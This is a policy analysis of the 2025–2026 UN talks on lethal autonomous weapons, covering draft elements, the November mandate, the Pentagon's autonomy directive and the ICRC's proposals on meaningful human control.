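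Delegations had argued for years about how to characterise LAWS. In September 2025, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, issued a revised characterisation mid-session, and the next day delegations discussed the ICRC's wording on the weapons' critical functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). The June 2026 text still referred to components that "can identify, select, and engage a target", according to *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point. On the last day, in den Bosch recorded the understanding on which the group had proceeded.

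The chair said that the characterisation depends on what a weapon "is capable of", not on the purpose of its design or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to include those two criteria and had not adopted them. On the chair's reading, the elements cover a naval gun that normally waits for an operator's approval but has a setting in which it fires by itself, even if the navy says it bought the gun for the supervised setting. This choice is sensible because outsiders can examine what a machine can do more easily than what its owner intends.

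His second clarification, about the phrase "specific group of targets", could matter more. He distinguished a group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system picks its own targets. A weapon that picks targets within a category stays inside the characterisation, which seems to imply that one sent against a specific group falls outside it.

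The elements would apparently not apply if an officer has identified six tanks on a road and launches munitions that divide those six among themselves, but they would apply if she orders the munitions to attack any tank in the valley. This distinction, which was not in the December draft, makes sense for a strike within a minute of her decision, when she knows what she is attacking. After an hour, the tanks may have passed a refugee column or another unit's vehicles, and the munitions would have to tell her six from everything else on the road. The chair's statement did not address elapsed time, and no delegation challenged his understanding before the formal meeting adjourned.

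### What the deletions change in practice

States appear to have kept the ban on using a weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit. On the last day, Türkiye referred to the paragraph with this ban as one of those containing "must". In den Bosch later told the preparatory meeting that the measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

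The elements no longer specify what makes this possible. Reviewers could have used the July wording to ask for failure rates and for records from which investigators could reconstruct a strike. They can still ask, but a government can answer that the text mentions neither. Understanding is also easier to claim than reliability, which engineers can measure. The wording on understanding had also changed on Thursday, because the chair accepted that a state can ensure that people are able to understand a weapon but can hardly ensure that they do understand it.

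Removing the reference to ethics probably has less direct effect. "Due regard for ethical considerations" would have been hard to enforce, and it was one clause in a measure about the chain of command. But it was also the draft's clearest sign that an attack could be lawful and still be wrong for a machine to carry out, a view held by many advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

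The Post claimed, according to IANS, that the two delegations removed a provision requiring humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch does not list this among the deletions, and the December draft had no such provision. Its nearest equivalent was a human's legal assessment of the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions, which is different from reviewing each target. A duty to approve every target would also have been odd in a text about weapons that by definition select their own targets.

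The deleted provision may have entered the draft later, or the Post may have summarized a more general duty to make legal assessments. The Post had documents that the public has not seen, so its report deserves some weight. But until the wording is public, it is unsafe to conclude that states had nearly agreed to put a person in the loop for every strike.

### What is left of the question about development

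The group's original question covered development as well as deployment and use, but according to Human Rights Watch, the adopted elements do not mention design or development. This is a large omission from the text, because the engineers of a weapon like the radar munition decide so much in advance.

The duties on use still put some pressure on designers. A commander cannot keep a weapon within a search area if its engineers gave it no way to stay there, so an army that takes the limits seriously will write them into its contracts. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the adopted measures apply at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. Legal reviews also remained in the near-final text. A review before purchase lets lawyers object while engineers can still change the weapon.

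That pressure works best when the same state designs and uses the weapon. If a company in one country sells the munition to an army in another, the duties on use fall on the buyer, and the paragraph that would have restrained the seller has been removed. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not deal with transfers and the risk of diversion, and India also wanted to work on diversion. Legal reviews may also vary between states. Türkiye said that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations, and noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that requires its parties to review new weapons. It also said that nothing in the report should limit legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data.

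The 2019 principle, which refers to various stages of the life cycle, still stands, so governments can keep discussing development. But the elements meant to shape the next instrument contain no agreed text on development for them to start from.

### The November mandate

The September report recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, citing Reuters) reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on Saturday 21 November without agreeing to those negotiations.

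The parties gave a group of governmental experts until 2028 to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the parties had missed an opportunity to start negotiations.

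Some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to its president's account, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* relays from the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Nakamitsu used "elaborate". The mandate still goes further than the previous one, which allowed the group to write only elements and required it to avoid prejudging what they would become. The new group is to work on the instrument itself and has to address its legal status.

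The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to RTS, and Reuters also lists Israel. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Neither report lists France or Germany among the opponents, and their September statements don't show that they opposed a binding agreement. France said that it could live with the revised draft, but noted that the draft was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Germany said that nothing kept it from joining consensus, and expected manufacture and transfer to be part of "future negotiations of an instrument". Both statements concern the draft of 3 September, and neither establishes whether France or Germany wanted the November mandate to promise a binding protocol.

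Support for negotiations had grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporting states in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by vote. In November, Reuters put support for binding rules at around 100 countries. The 70 parties are a majority of the CCW's 128, which would be enough under Article 8 to call a conference on a new protocol. Under the consensus practice, however, they cannot adopt a protocol over an objection, and a government that opposed binding rules in 2026 can object again in 2028.

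## The view that existing law is enough

The governments that opposed a binding agreement in November 2026 argue that the law of armed conflict already governs autonomous weapons, because it binds people and regulates the effects of attacks. A commander who unlawfully shells a crowded market commits the same violation whether she aimed the gun or launched a munition that selected its own target. On this view, she may control a weapon in whatever way suits that weapon, as long as the attack complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

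The ICRC wants new rules but accepts much of this reasoning. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the GGE in September 2026 that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC concludes that users need, at a minimum, the draft's limits on such things as targets, duration and area. Canada drew a looser conclusion from a similar premise, saying that people can exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, and that the draft's measures were not cumulative obligations.

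The United Kingdom based its legal argument in that debate on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to judge the civilian harm and military advantage they expect. It argued that armed forces apply those judgements through "measures of control", and that direct control by a person is only one such measure. Israel mentioned others, including system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon.

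The same article's duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack creates little difficulty for a weapon that strikes within a minute of launch. But an officer who has no link to the radar-hunting munition cannot cancel or suspend its attack, and the article does not specify whether she may launch it without a link.

### The American, Russian and Turkish positions

The United States' formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Pentagon policy. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), says "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. The right level can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. In an example from the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a counter-drone gun under heavy attack may need less human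 input than a munition loitering over a city.

That commentary identifies three arguments that American delegates repeat in Geneva. The first is that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards would handicap forces fighting adversaries who ignore those standards. The third is that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, whatever the machine does.

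In March 2026, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that many delegations objected that this would not be enough to protect civilians or uphold the law. "Good faith" describes the commander's state of mind and "care" describes how she decides, but neither covers what she can do to the weapon after launch. The phrase has some legal basis, since a commander has to act on the information available at the time. But an honest and careful commander can still launch a munition with a fault that nobody has told her about.

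The argument against a one-size-fits-all threshold does not fully explain the American refusal, because the draft's phrase at the time, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was also flexible. The United States presumably objected to "control" because the word suggests a continuing ability to affect the weapon. Israel gave this reason in September, saying that joining "judgement" and "control" encouraged readers to infer ongoing human control over the system.

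Russia, by contrast, uses the term "human control". According to the United Nations transcript, it told the September preparatory meeting that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". Russia therefore accepts the principle but objects to other states specifying what human control requires. Its statement did not describe any form of control that Russia uses.

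Türkiye qualified its consent the most. Besides denying that the text requires constant, direct control, it recorded that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" only restates duties each state already has. According to the United Nations transcript, it added that accepting the elements did not mean acknowledging them as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, or a step towards one. On this reading, the elements are a technical reference that governments can consult but are not obliged to follow.

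At the November conference, the United States proposed spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. States eventually adopted a shorter mandate.

### Could a fixed rule cost civilian lives?

The more ambitious argument is that a fixed requirement could forbid a weapon that protects civilians better than a person would. Ireland had suggested that people should retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied in September that missiles may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system's operation. A rule that slows the defence of a town against such missiles would endanger the people it is supposed to protect.

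The United States applied the argument to attacks as well, saying in a March 2018 paper that automated functions can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. President Trump's 2026 order on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, refers to precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

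The anti-tank artillery system that states heard about in 2018 illustrates the objection to a fixed rule. Its munitions destroy themselves if they find no target, but a rule requiring every weapon to have an abort function would still ban it. The gunners might then use ordinary shells, which nobody can call back either and which explode whether or not a tank is there. For this weapon, the objection seems right.

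Whether a more precise weapon spares civilians depends on the alternative, though. The gunners could also wait, or send a drone whose pilot can see the road. Precision may also tempt commanders to attack where they would never have used ordinary shells, so that each strike does less damage but more strikes happen near civilians. And hitting the selected target is different from selecting the right one. A munition can hit exactly the vehicle its software selected even if that vehicle is an ambulance. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, doubts that the systems can understand context as people do and considers the risk that they will misidentify targets "incredibly high", according to an IBTimes UK report on an NPR interview.

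The United States and Russia claim that autonomy can reduce harm. To show that a particular weapon does so, a government would need to know its error rate in realistic conditions and the error rate of people doing the same job. The weapon would also have to behave consistently enough for the test results to apply in combat. It is therefore odd that, according to IANS, the two governments had the requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation removed in September. They may have feared that the words would become new legal tests, but without some such test, other states have little reason to accept the humanitarian claim.

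Singapore's objection also applies only to some of the proposals. It is a good reason not to require constant supervision, but the draft elements never required it. Limiting where and for how long a weapon may operate would not slow down a missile-defence gun. The draft measures set no maximum area or duration, so a government could have chosen limits to suit each weapon.

### How the Pentagon directive works

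The United States has published rules that show what this view means in practice. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012, covers weapons from design to use. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons, according to experts who spoke to Breaking Defense.

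The directive requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Its glossary defines "failure" and "target selection", but not "appropriate levels". The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

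The rest of the directive is more concrete. The armed services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and again after significant changes. The tests should give confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its users intended. A weapon that cannot do this must stop or get further input from an operator. Designers must also minimise failures, but the directive defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

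The services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and the procedures for using it. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. These requirements are stricter than the CCW draft of December 2025, which did not mention certification. Experiments can test whether such training makes people better at catching a machine's errors.

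Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily. It should show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, report the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements are useful, but they mostly concern the machine. An operator could know that her weapon is armed, tracking and working normally and still have no independent evidence of what it is tracking.

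A procedure for deactivation also does not guarantee that someone can stop an attack. The directive defines operator-supervised weapons as those that let an operator intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. These are only one kind of autonomous weapon it covers, so a weapon that nobody can override after launch may still be allowed under the directive. For weapons that use AI, the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

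### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. The officials check the design, test plans or results, training, interfaces and legal review. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment requires a new review.

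The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or platforms with people aboard, by firing at equipment in sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
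- Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still need testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying weapons. Sparing missile defence the longer process makes sense, because a ship's crew may have no other protection. But a crewed aircraft still counts as equipment, so the exemption for defensive weapons seems to include some that could shoot one down by mistake.

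The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a specific group. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as one, but not a particular model of tank. The chair of the CCW group drew nearly the same distinction, and also used a formation as an example, when he clarified the group's characterisation of LAWS in September 2026. The directive also treats some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although they find the target only after launch. For these missiles to qualify, the operator has to follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile's sensor switches on.

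The radar-hunting munition would not be exempt, since it chooses among radars of a given type and is used to attack. The reviewers would ask whether it keeps to the intended time and area, and whether its design and planned use account for the risk to anything that is not a target. A version without a radio link could pass if it reliably shut itself down at the end of its search. But when the radar truck drives into the village, the munition is still inside its search area and working as designed. Whether it should attack then depends on whether the reviewers foresaw this or whether headquarters drew the area so that it could not happen.

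The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

Trump's memorandum directed the Secretary of War (his administration's title for the defence secretary) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS, and there was no public report of one by early December. The 2023 text is the latest public version, though an unpublished revision is possible because the secretary has 30 days by law to notify the defence committees of a change.

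It is therefore unknown what the update will change, and the White House memorandum gives mixed indications. It requires the military's AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that definition to every autonomous weapon, it would require more control than the 2023 directive does, and probably more than American delegates would accept in Geneva. But the memorandum also orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials could decide that a second senior review is one of them.

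Other Pentagon documents suggest that the department expects to rely more on autonomy. In April, it revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Under the doctrine, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This account of current practice is compatible with the doctrine, which describes the future.

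The department is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants in initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Part of its mission is to field cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. This will probably give the reviewers more weapons to examine and less time for each.

Outside experts have focused on definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing ones because people routinely confuse the categories. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that chooses targets and directs drones to them, even if no individual drone selects its own target. This would close a gap, because a reviewer who looked only at the drone might assume a person had assigned the target and classify the drone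 as semi-autonomous.

### Can other states check?

The main objection to leaving the standard to each government is that other governments cannot tell whether the standard has been met. Austria warned the preparatory meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Suppose two armies buy the same radar munition. One allows a ten-minute search over open desert, and the other allows an all-day search over a province with several towns. Both can report that their officers exercised appropriate judgement, and neither has broken a standard that the other could cite.

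In March, Pakistan raised a related objection to delegations that rejected human control because IHL does not mention it. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether a safeguard can respond to the challenges of this century, not whether the words are already in the law.

A government can also change its national standard whenever it wants. Varella cites the reported wording of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The 2023 directive requires human judgment rather than human control, so this clause may prohibit little. The Pentagon could also change what the clause prohibits by rewriting the directive, without renegotiating the contract.

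Defenders reply that legal review and command responsibility already provide a check. The directive requires lawyers to examine whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law before the department acquires or modifies it. Weapons that go to senior review need a preliminary legal review before development and a complete one before fielding. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war. Congress receives an annual report on autonomous weapons that the military has approved or deployed. Many governments have published less about their own procedures.

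The value of legal review depends on how thorough it is. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough for a jammer or a familiar gun. But many counter-drone weapons would presumably be exempt from senior review as defensive systems, so legal review would be one of the few independent checks on them.

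A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, also gives some evidence of how closely the Pentagon follows its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that among officials in charge of ten military AI projects, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that has less force than the directive. Still, another government could not have discovered these problems if the American auditor had not published its findings.

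Command responsibility works only after an attack, and only if investigators can establish what the commander knew. If she used an approved weapon in good faith and it misidentified a bus, she may have committed no crime. Her state would still be responsible for any violation, but it would also hold most of the evidence. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, told Reuters that some states want new rules because they see such accountability gaps.

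Defenders of existing law reply, more convincingly, that a treaty would be hard to verify too. An inspector cannot tell from a munition's casing how long its software will search for targets, and no army will hand over its code. Even so, agreed limits on time, area and targets would let other governments ask specific questions after a strike. If the wreckage lay in a town fifty kilometres from the front, the state that launched the munition would have to explain how the strike complied with the limits it had accepted.

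## The view that human control must be written into new rules

People who want new rules agree that the law of armed conflict already binds the commander, but they object that it does not specify how much she must know before she activates a weapon that picks its own targets. In a paper for CCW delegates, the British campaign organisation Article 36 (2016) gave the example of a commander who might reasonably send such a weapon against a group of fighting vehicles in a small area she knows well. As the vehicles spread out, she knows less about what is near them. At some point her legal assessment becomes a guess, but the law does not specify when.

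Part of the difficulty is what counts as an "attack". A commander has to apply the legal rules to each attack, and one attack can include several shots at several vehicles. If a munition's whole day of searching counts as one attack, she makes one legal judgment in the morning for everything it does until night. The organization Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way, and that national weapons reviews would not help because the reviewers would use the broader meaning too. The ICRC prefers a narrow reading, in which each target the weapon engages is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It acknowledges that governments disagree about this and about which limits follow from existing law.

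Agreed limits would settle part of that disagreement and give armies a common standard for training. If states agreed that the radar-hunting munition may search for at most thirty minutes, and only in a mapped area without towns, instructors in every army could teach that limit and test operators on it. Outsiders checking a strike would find it harder to establish when the munition was launched than where it hit.

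### From a phrase to a set of conditions

UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 derived it from two premises, which also appear in a briefing paper for the same 2016 meeting by Roff and Moyes (2016), *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. Together, the premises imply that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial.

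The word "meaningful" marks that threshold without specifying where it lies. In *Evaluating human control*, Article 36 described the phrase as a "placeholder". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) wrote that its "constructive ambiguity" made dialogue easier, but they also wanted to define it more precisely.

In a 2016 paper, Article 36 called for several elements of human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with the potential to intervene, and accountability. Accountability mostly matters after an attack. The other elements, together with the authority to act on a judgement, suggest five conditions that a weapon and its users could meet or fail.

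| Condition | What would meet it | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The user knows what the sensors respond to and what else is in the area | Fails if nobody has checked the area for weather radars |
| Time | The user's judgement is recent enough for the facts still to hold | Fails after forty minutes if enemy radars can move into villages |
| Authority | The person who sees a problem may refuse or stop the attack | Depends on standing orders more than on the munition |
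| Predictability | Tests in similar conditions show what it attacks and how often it errs | Fails if the enemy can imitate or alter signals in ways nobody has tested |
| Ability to stop | Someone can call it off, or it shuts down before the judgement is out of date | Without a radio link, passes only if the search is short |

Whether a weapon meets most of these conditions depends on where and how an army uses it. The radar munition could meet them during a ten-minute search over open desert but not during an all-day search over a province with several towns. Article 36 adds that the commander's aims may change during a long search.

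The conditions also include users' functional understanding of the system, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes as a key component of meaningful human control. On that view, a controllable weapon can still lack meaningful human control if its operator is untrained.

### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all others.

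The first ban covers weapons whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they function and what effects they will have. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Its likely examples include weapons that use machine learning and certain swarms, whose combined behaviour a commander could estimate only as a set of probabilities. In the ICRC's view, existing law already forbids such weapons, so the ban would mainly spell out what the law requires. It would still leave room for dispute, because users need to predict effects only with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which the ICRC does not quantify.

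The second ban covers weapons that target people. In a working paper for the GGE's last session, the ICRC proposed prohibiting weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the ban on anti-personnel mines. The prohibition would depend on what sets the weapon off, so a munition that detects tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew.

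The ICRC reasons that a person's legal protection depends on conduct and intention, which can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others take it only as a wish to negotiate. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses his protection during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them. Engineers cannot write these differences into a general target profile. A swarm that could not recognise surrendering or wounded soldiers might leave no survivors, which could violate the rule against denying quarter.

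People make these mistakes too, and the ICRC acknowledges that such decisions are already complex for them. Its legal argument is that someone must assess the particular person at the time, but the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who that person will be. The paper does not compare the error rates of soldiers and machines. The ICRC also has a practical concern that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons too.

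### Why limits set before launch count as control

The ICRC would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. Sensors cannot easily establish whether an ordinary object is being used for a military purpose. A weapon designed to detect utility trucks carrying soldiers may detect the same model carrying fleeing families. One designed to detect a type of military submarine by its sound is much less likely to mistake a merchant ship for its target.

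This restriction doesn't prevent a strike on the enemy radar that moves into a village. It is still a military radar, but destroying it there may kill too many people. For that case, the ICRC relies on limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how many times it can strike.

The user does not choose the specific target, so she must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any time during the search, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. Nobody can do this for a search that covers a province and lasts a whole day, but a thirty-minute search over empty land has few enough possibilities for her to consider. The limits therefore count as control because they let her decide which outcomes are possible, even though the munition determines which one occurs. A cap on the number of strikes also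 means that someone must reassess the situation before another weapon is launched.

The ICRC's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present is much stricter than the other proposed limits. The ICRC maintains that armies already use most of these weapons this way, and that a person supervises almost all of them in real time. That description probably fits missile defence at sea better than the munitions armies are now buying for attacks on land. The two additions the ICRC proposed to states in August 2026 covered people and objects that are military by nature, but did not include this restriction.

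The ICRC does not treat limits as a full substitute for supervision. It wants users to be able to supervise, intervene and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible", and wants the weapon to self-destruct or self-neutralise where that isn't possible. It argues that instructions issued before an attack are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues.

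According to the ICRC, the officer without a radio link cannot use her choice of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If she could feasibly use a munition with a link or a piloted drone instead, and that would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require it. If she has no such alternative, the limits on her search matter more.

### A broad but uneven group of supporters

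The states that favour new rules agree more on vocabulary than on a programme. Argentina and 22 other states (2022), including Austria, asked the GGE to acknowledge the "centrality of the human element in the use of force". Three years later, eleven European members of NATO submitted a *Working paper on the "human element"*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists its sponsors as Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Of these, only Luxembourg had also sponsored the 2022 paper, so the phrase had spread to some of Europe's larger military powers.

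Another eleven states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Poland, submitted draft articles in 2025 "on the basis of international humanitarian law". No state sponsored both papers, but each paper had NATO members among its sponsors.

The division continued that November, when Brazil and 41 other states (2025) said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. Ten of the eleven sponsors of the human-element paper were among them, all but the Netherlands, which presumably stayed out because its ambassador was chairing the group. None of the sponsors of the other draft joined. The 42 states wanted to negotiate "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, which may have made it easier for France and Germany to sign.

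The term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" had wider support. According to Reaching Critical Will, Australia and the United Kingdom backed it in 2025 alongside Austria, Germany and the ICRC. A government could evidently support the term without calling for negotiations on it.

Stop Killer Robots wants stricter rules than many of these governments do. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the coalition would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. This is close to the ICRC's programme. Cordula Droege, an ICRC official, said the aim was "not about banning all autonomous weapon systems" (*The Guardian*, quoted in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*).

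The campaigners rely more on ethics, however. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) objects that the talks have concentrated on compliance with the law and risk playing down the broader importance of human control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) gave the dignity of human life as one reason to require control, along with compliance and accountability. Better sensors could weaken an argument based on mistakes, but someone concerned with dignity would still object to a machine that killed only enemy fighters and never made an error.

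The campaigners also want to move faster. Stop Killer Robots considered one year enough to negotiate a treaty and wants willing states to go ahead if others refuse. It favours using the Article 8 procedure if consensus fails, and expects the resulting conference to be open to states outside the CCW.

### China's five characteristics

China also proposes a ban, but on a category so narrow that it may contain no actual weapon. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five characteristics of "unacceptable" systems:

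- They carry a sufficiently lethal payload.
- No person intervenes or exercises control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn by themselves and expand their capabilities beyond what people expect.

China suggests that states could ban weapons with all five characteristics, following the example of the protocol on blinding lasers. But a weapon with the fourth characteristic alone is already unlawful because it is indiscriminate, so the ban would add little to existing law. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, Canada was concerned in 2022 that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal weapons.

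China describes "acceptable" weapons as "always under human control" and says people can suspend them "at any time". Read literally, this is stricter than the rolling text of December 2025, which would have let a weapon destroy itself instead. The radar munition without a link fits neither China's acceptable category nor its banned one, because nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't attack regardless of target or learn in flight. The paper does not address weapons in between, and it leaves each country to choose its own measures for the acceptable ones.

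The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) concludes that requiring all five criteria to be met excludes many capabilities that China itself is developing. The commentary attributes to China a demand for "meaningful human control", but the 2022 paper uses only "human control", which a person with a stop button and very little information might satisfy. China supports a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, China abstained on a resolution about the weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, while 156 states voted for it and the United States and Russia voted against.

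### Can a treaty define control, and will the definition last?

Critics of "meaningful human control" object that nobody has defined it. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "sufficient" and "effective" would be just as vague until states described the control they wanted. This is a fair answer to the United States, whose directive does not define "appropriate levels" of judgement. But Article 36 admitted that its key elements of meaningful human control do not immediately settle how much control is enough. The drafts that states negotiated ten years later still contained no figures.

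The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides a better reply. As the ICRC notes, it makes an exception for weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is designed to detect and engage a single object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A manufacturer can check a design against these requirements. The anti-tank shell that delegates heard about in 2018 carries two munitions, well under the limit. States can therefore turn part of what they mean by control into engineering requirements. They could set separate time limits for different environments, since ten minutes at sea is very different from ten minutes over a city and a single limit for every autonomous weapon would be crude. Alternatively, they could require commanders to record a limit and the reasons for it before each launch.

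A more serious criticism is that rules written now could prevent later improvements. *Machine Learning Weapons* (2020), a law article published at Georgetown, argues that machine learning may make human control unnecessary or even harmful to compliance with the law.

The proposed limits on time and area would still allow weapons with better sensors. Article 36 also argues that because the law addresses people, a commander must judge the attack however capable the machine is. This argument establishes who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the commander's judgement will produce better results than the machine's.

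The ban on targeting people is more open to this criticism because it would still apply if sensors improved. States can revise such rules. They restricted mines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but each change made the rules stricter. Under the CCW's consensus practice, one government could block the removal of an outdated restriction, so a new protocol would need scheduled reviews and preferably an easier way to amend its technical provisions.

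### What states outside a treaty would gain

If an army gave up weapons that target people, an enemy could still use them against its infantry. The ICRC concedes that fear of this has hampered the elimination of anti-personnel mines, because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. The risk is real, since the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules.

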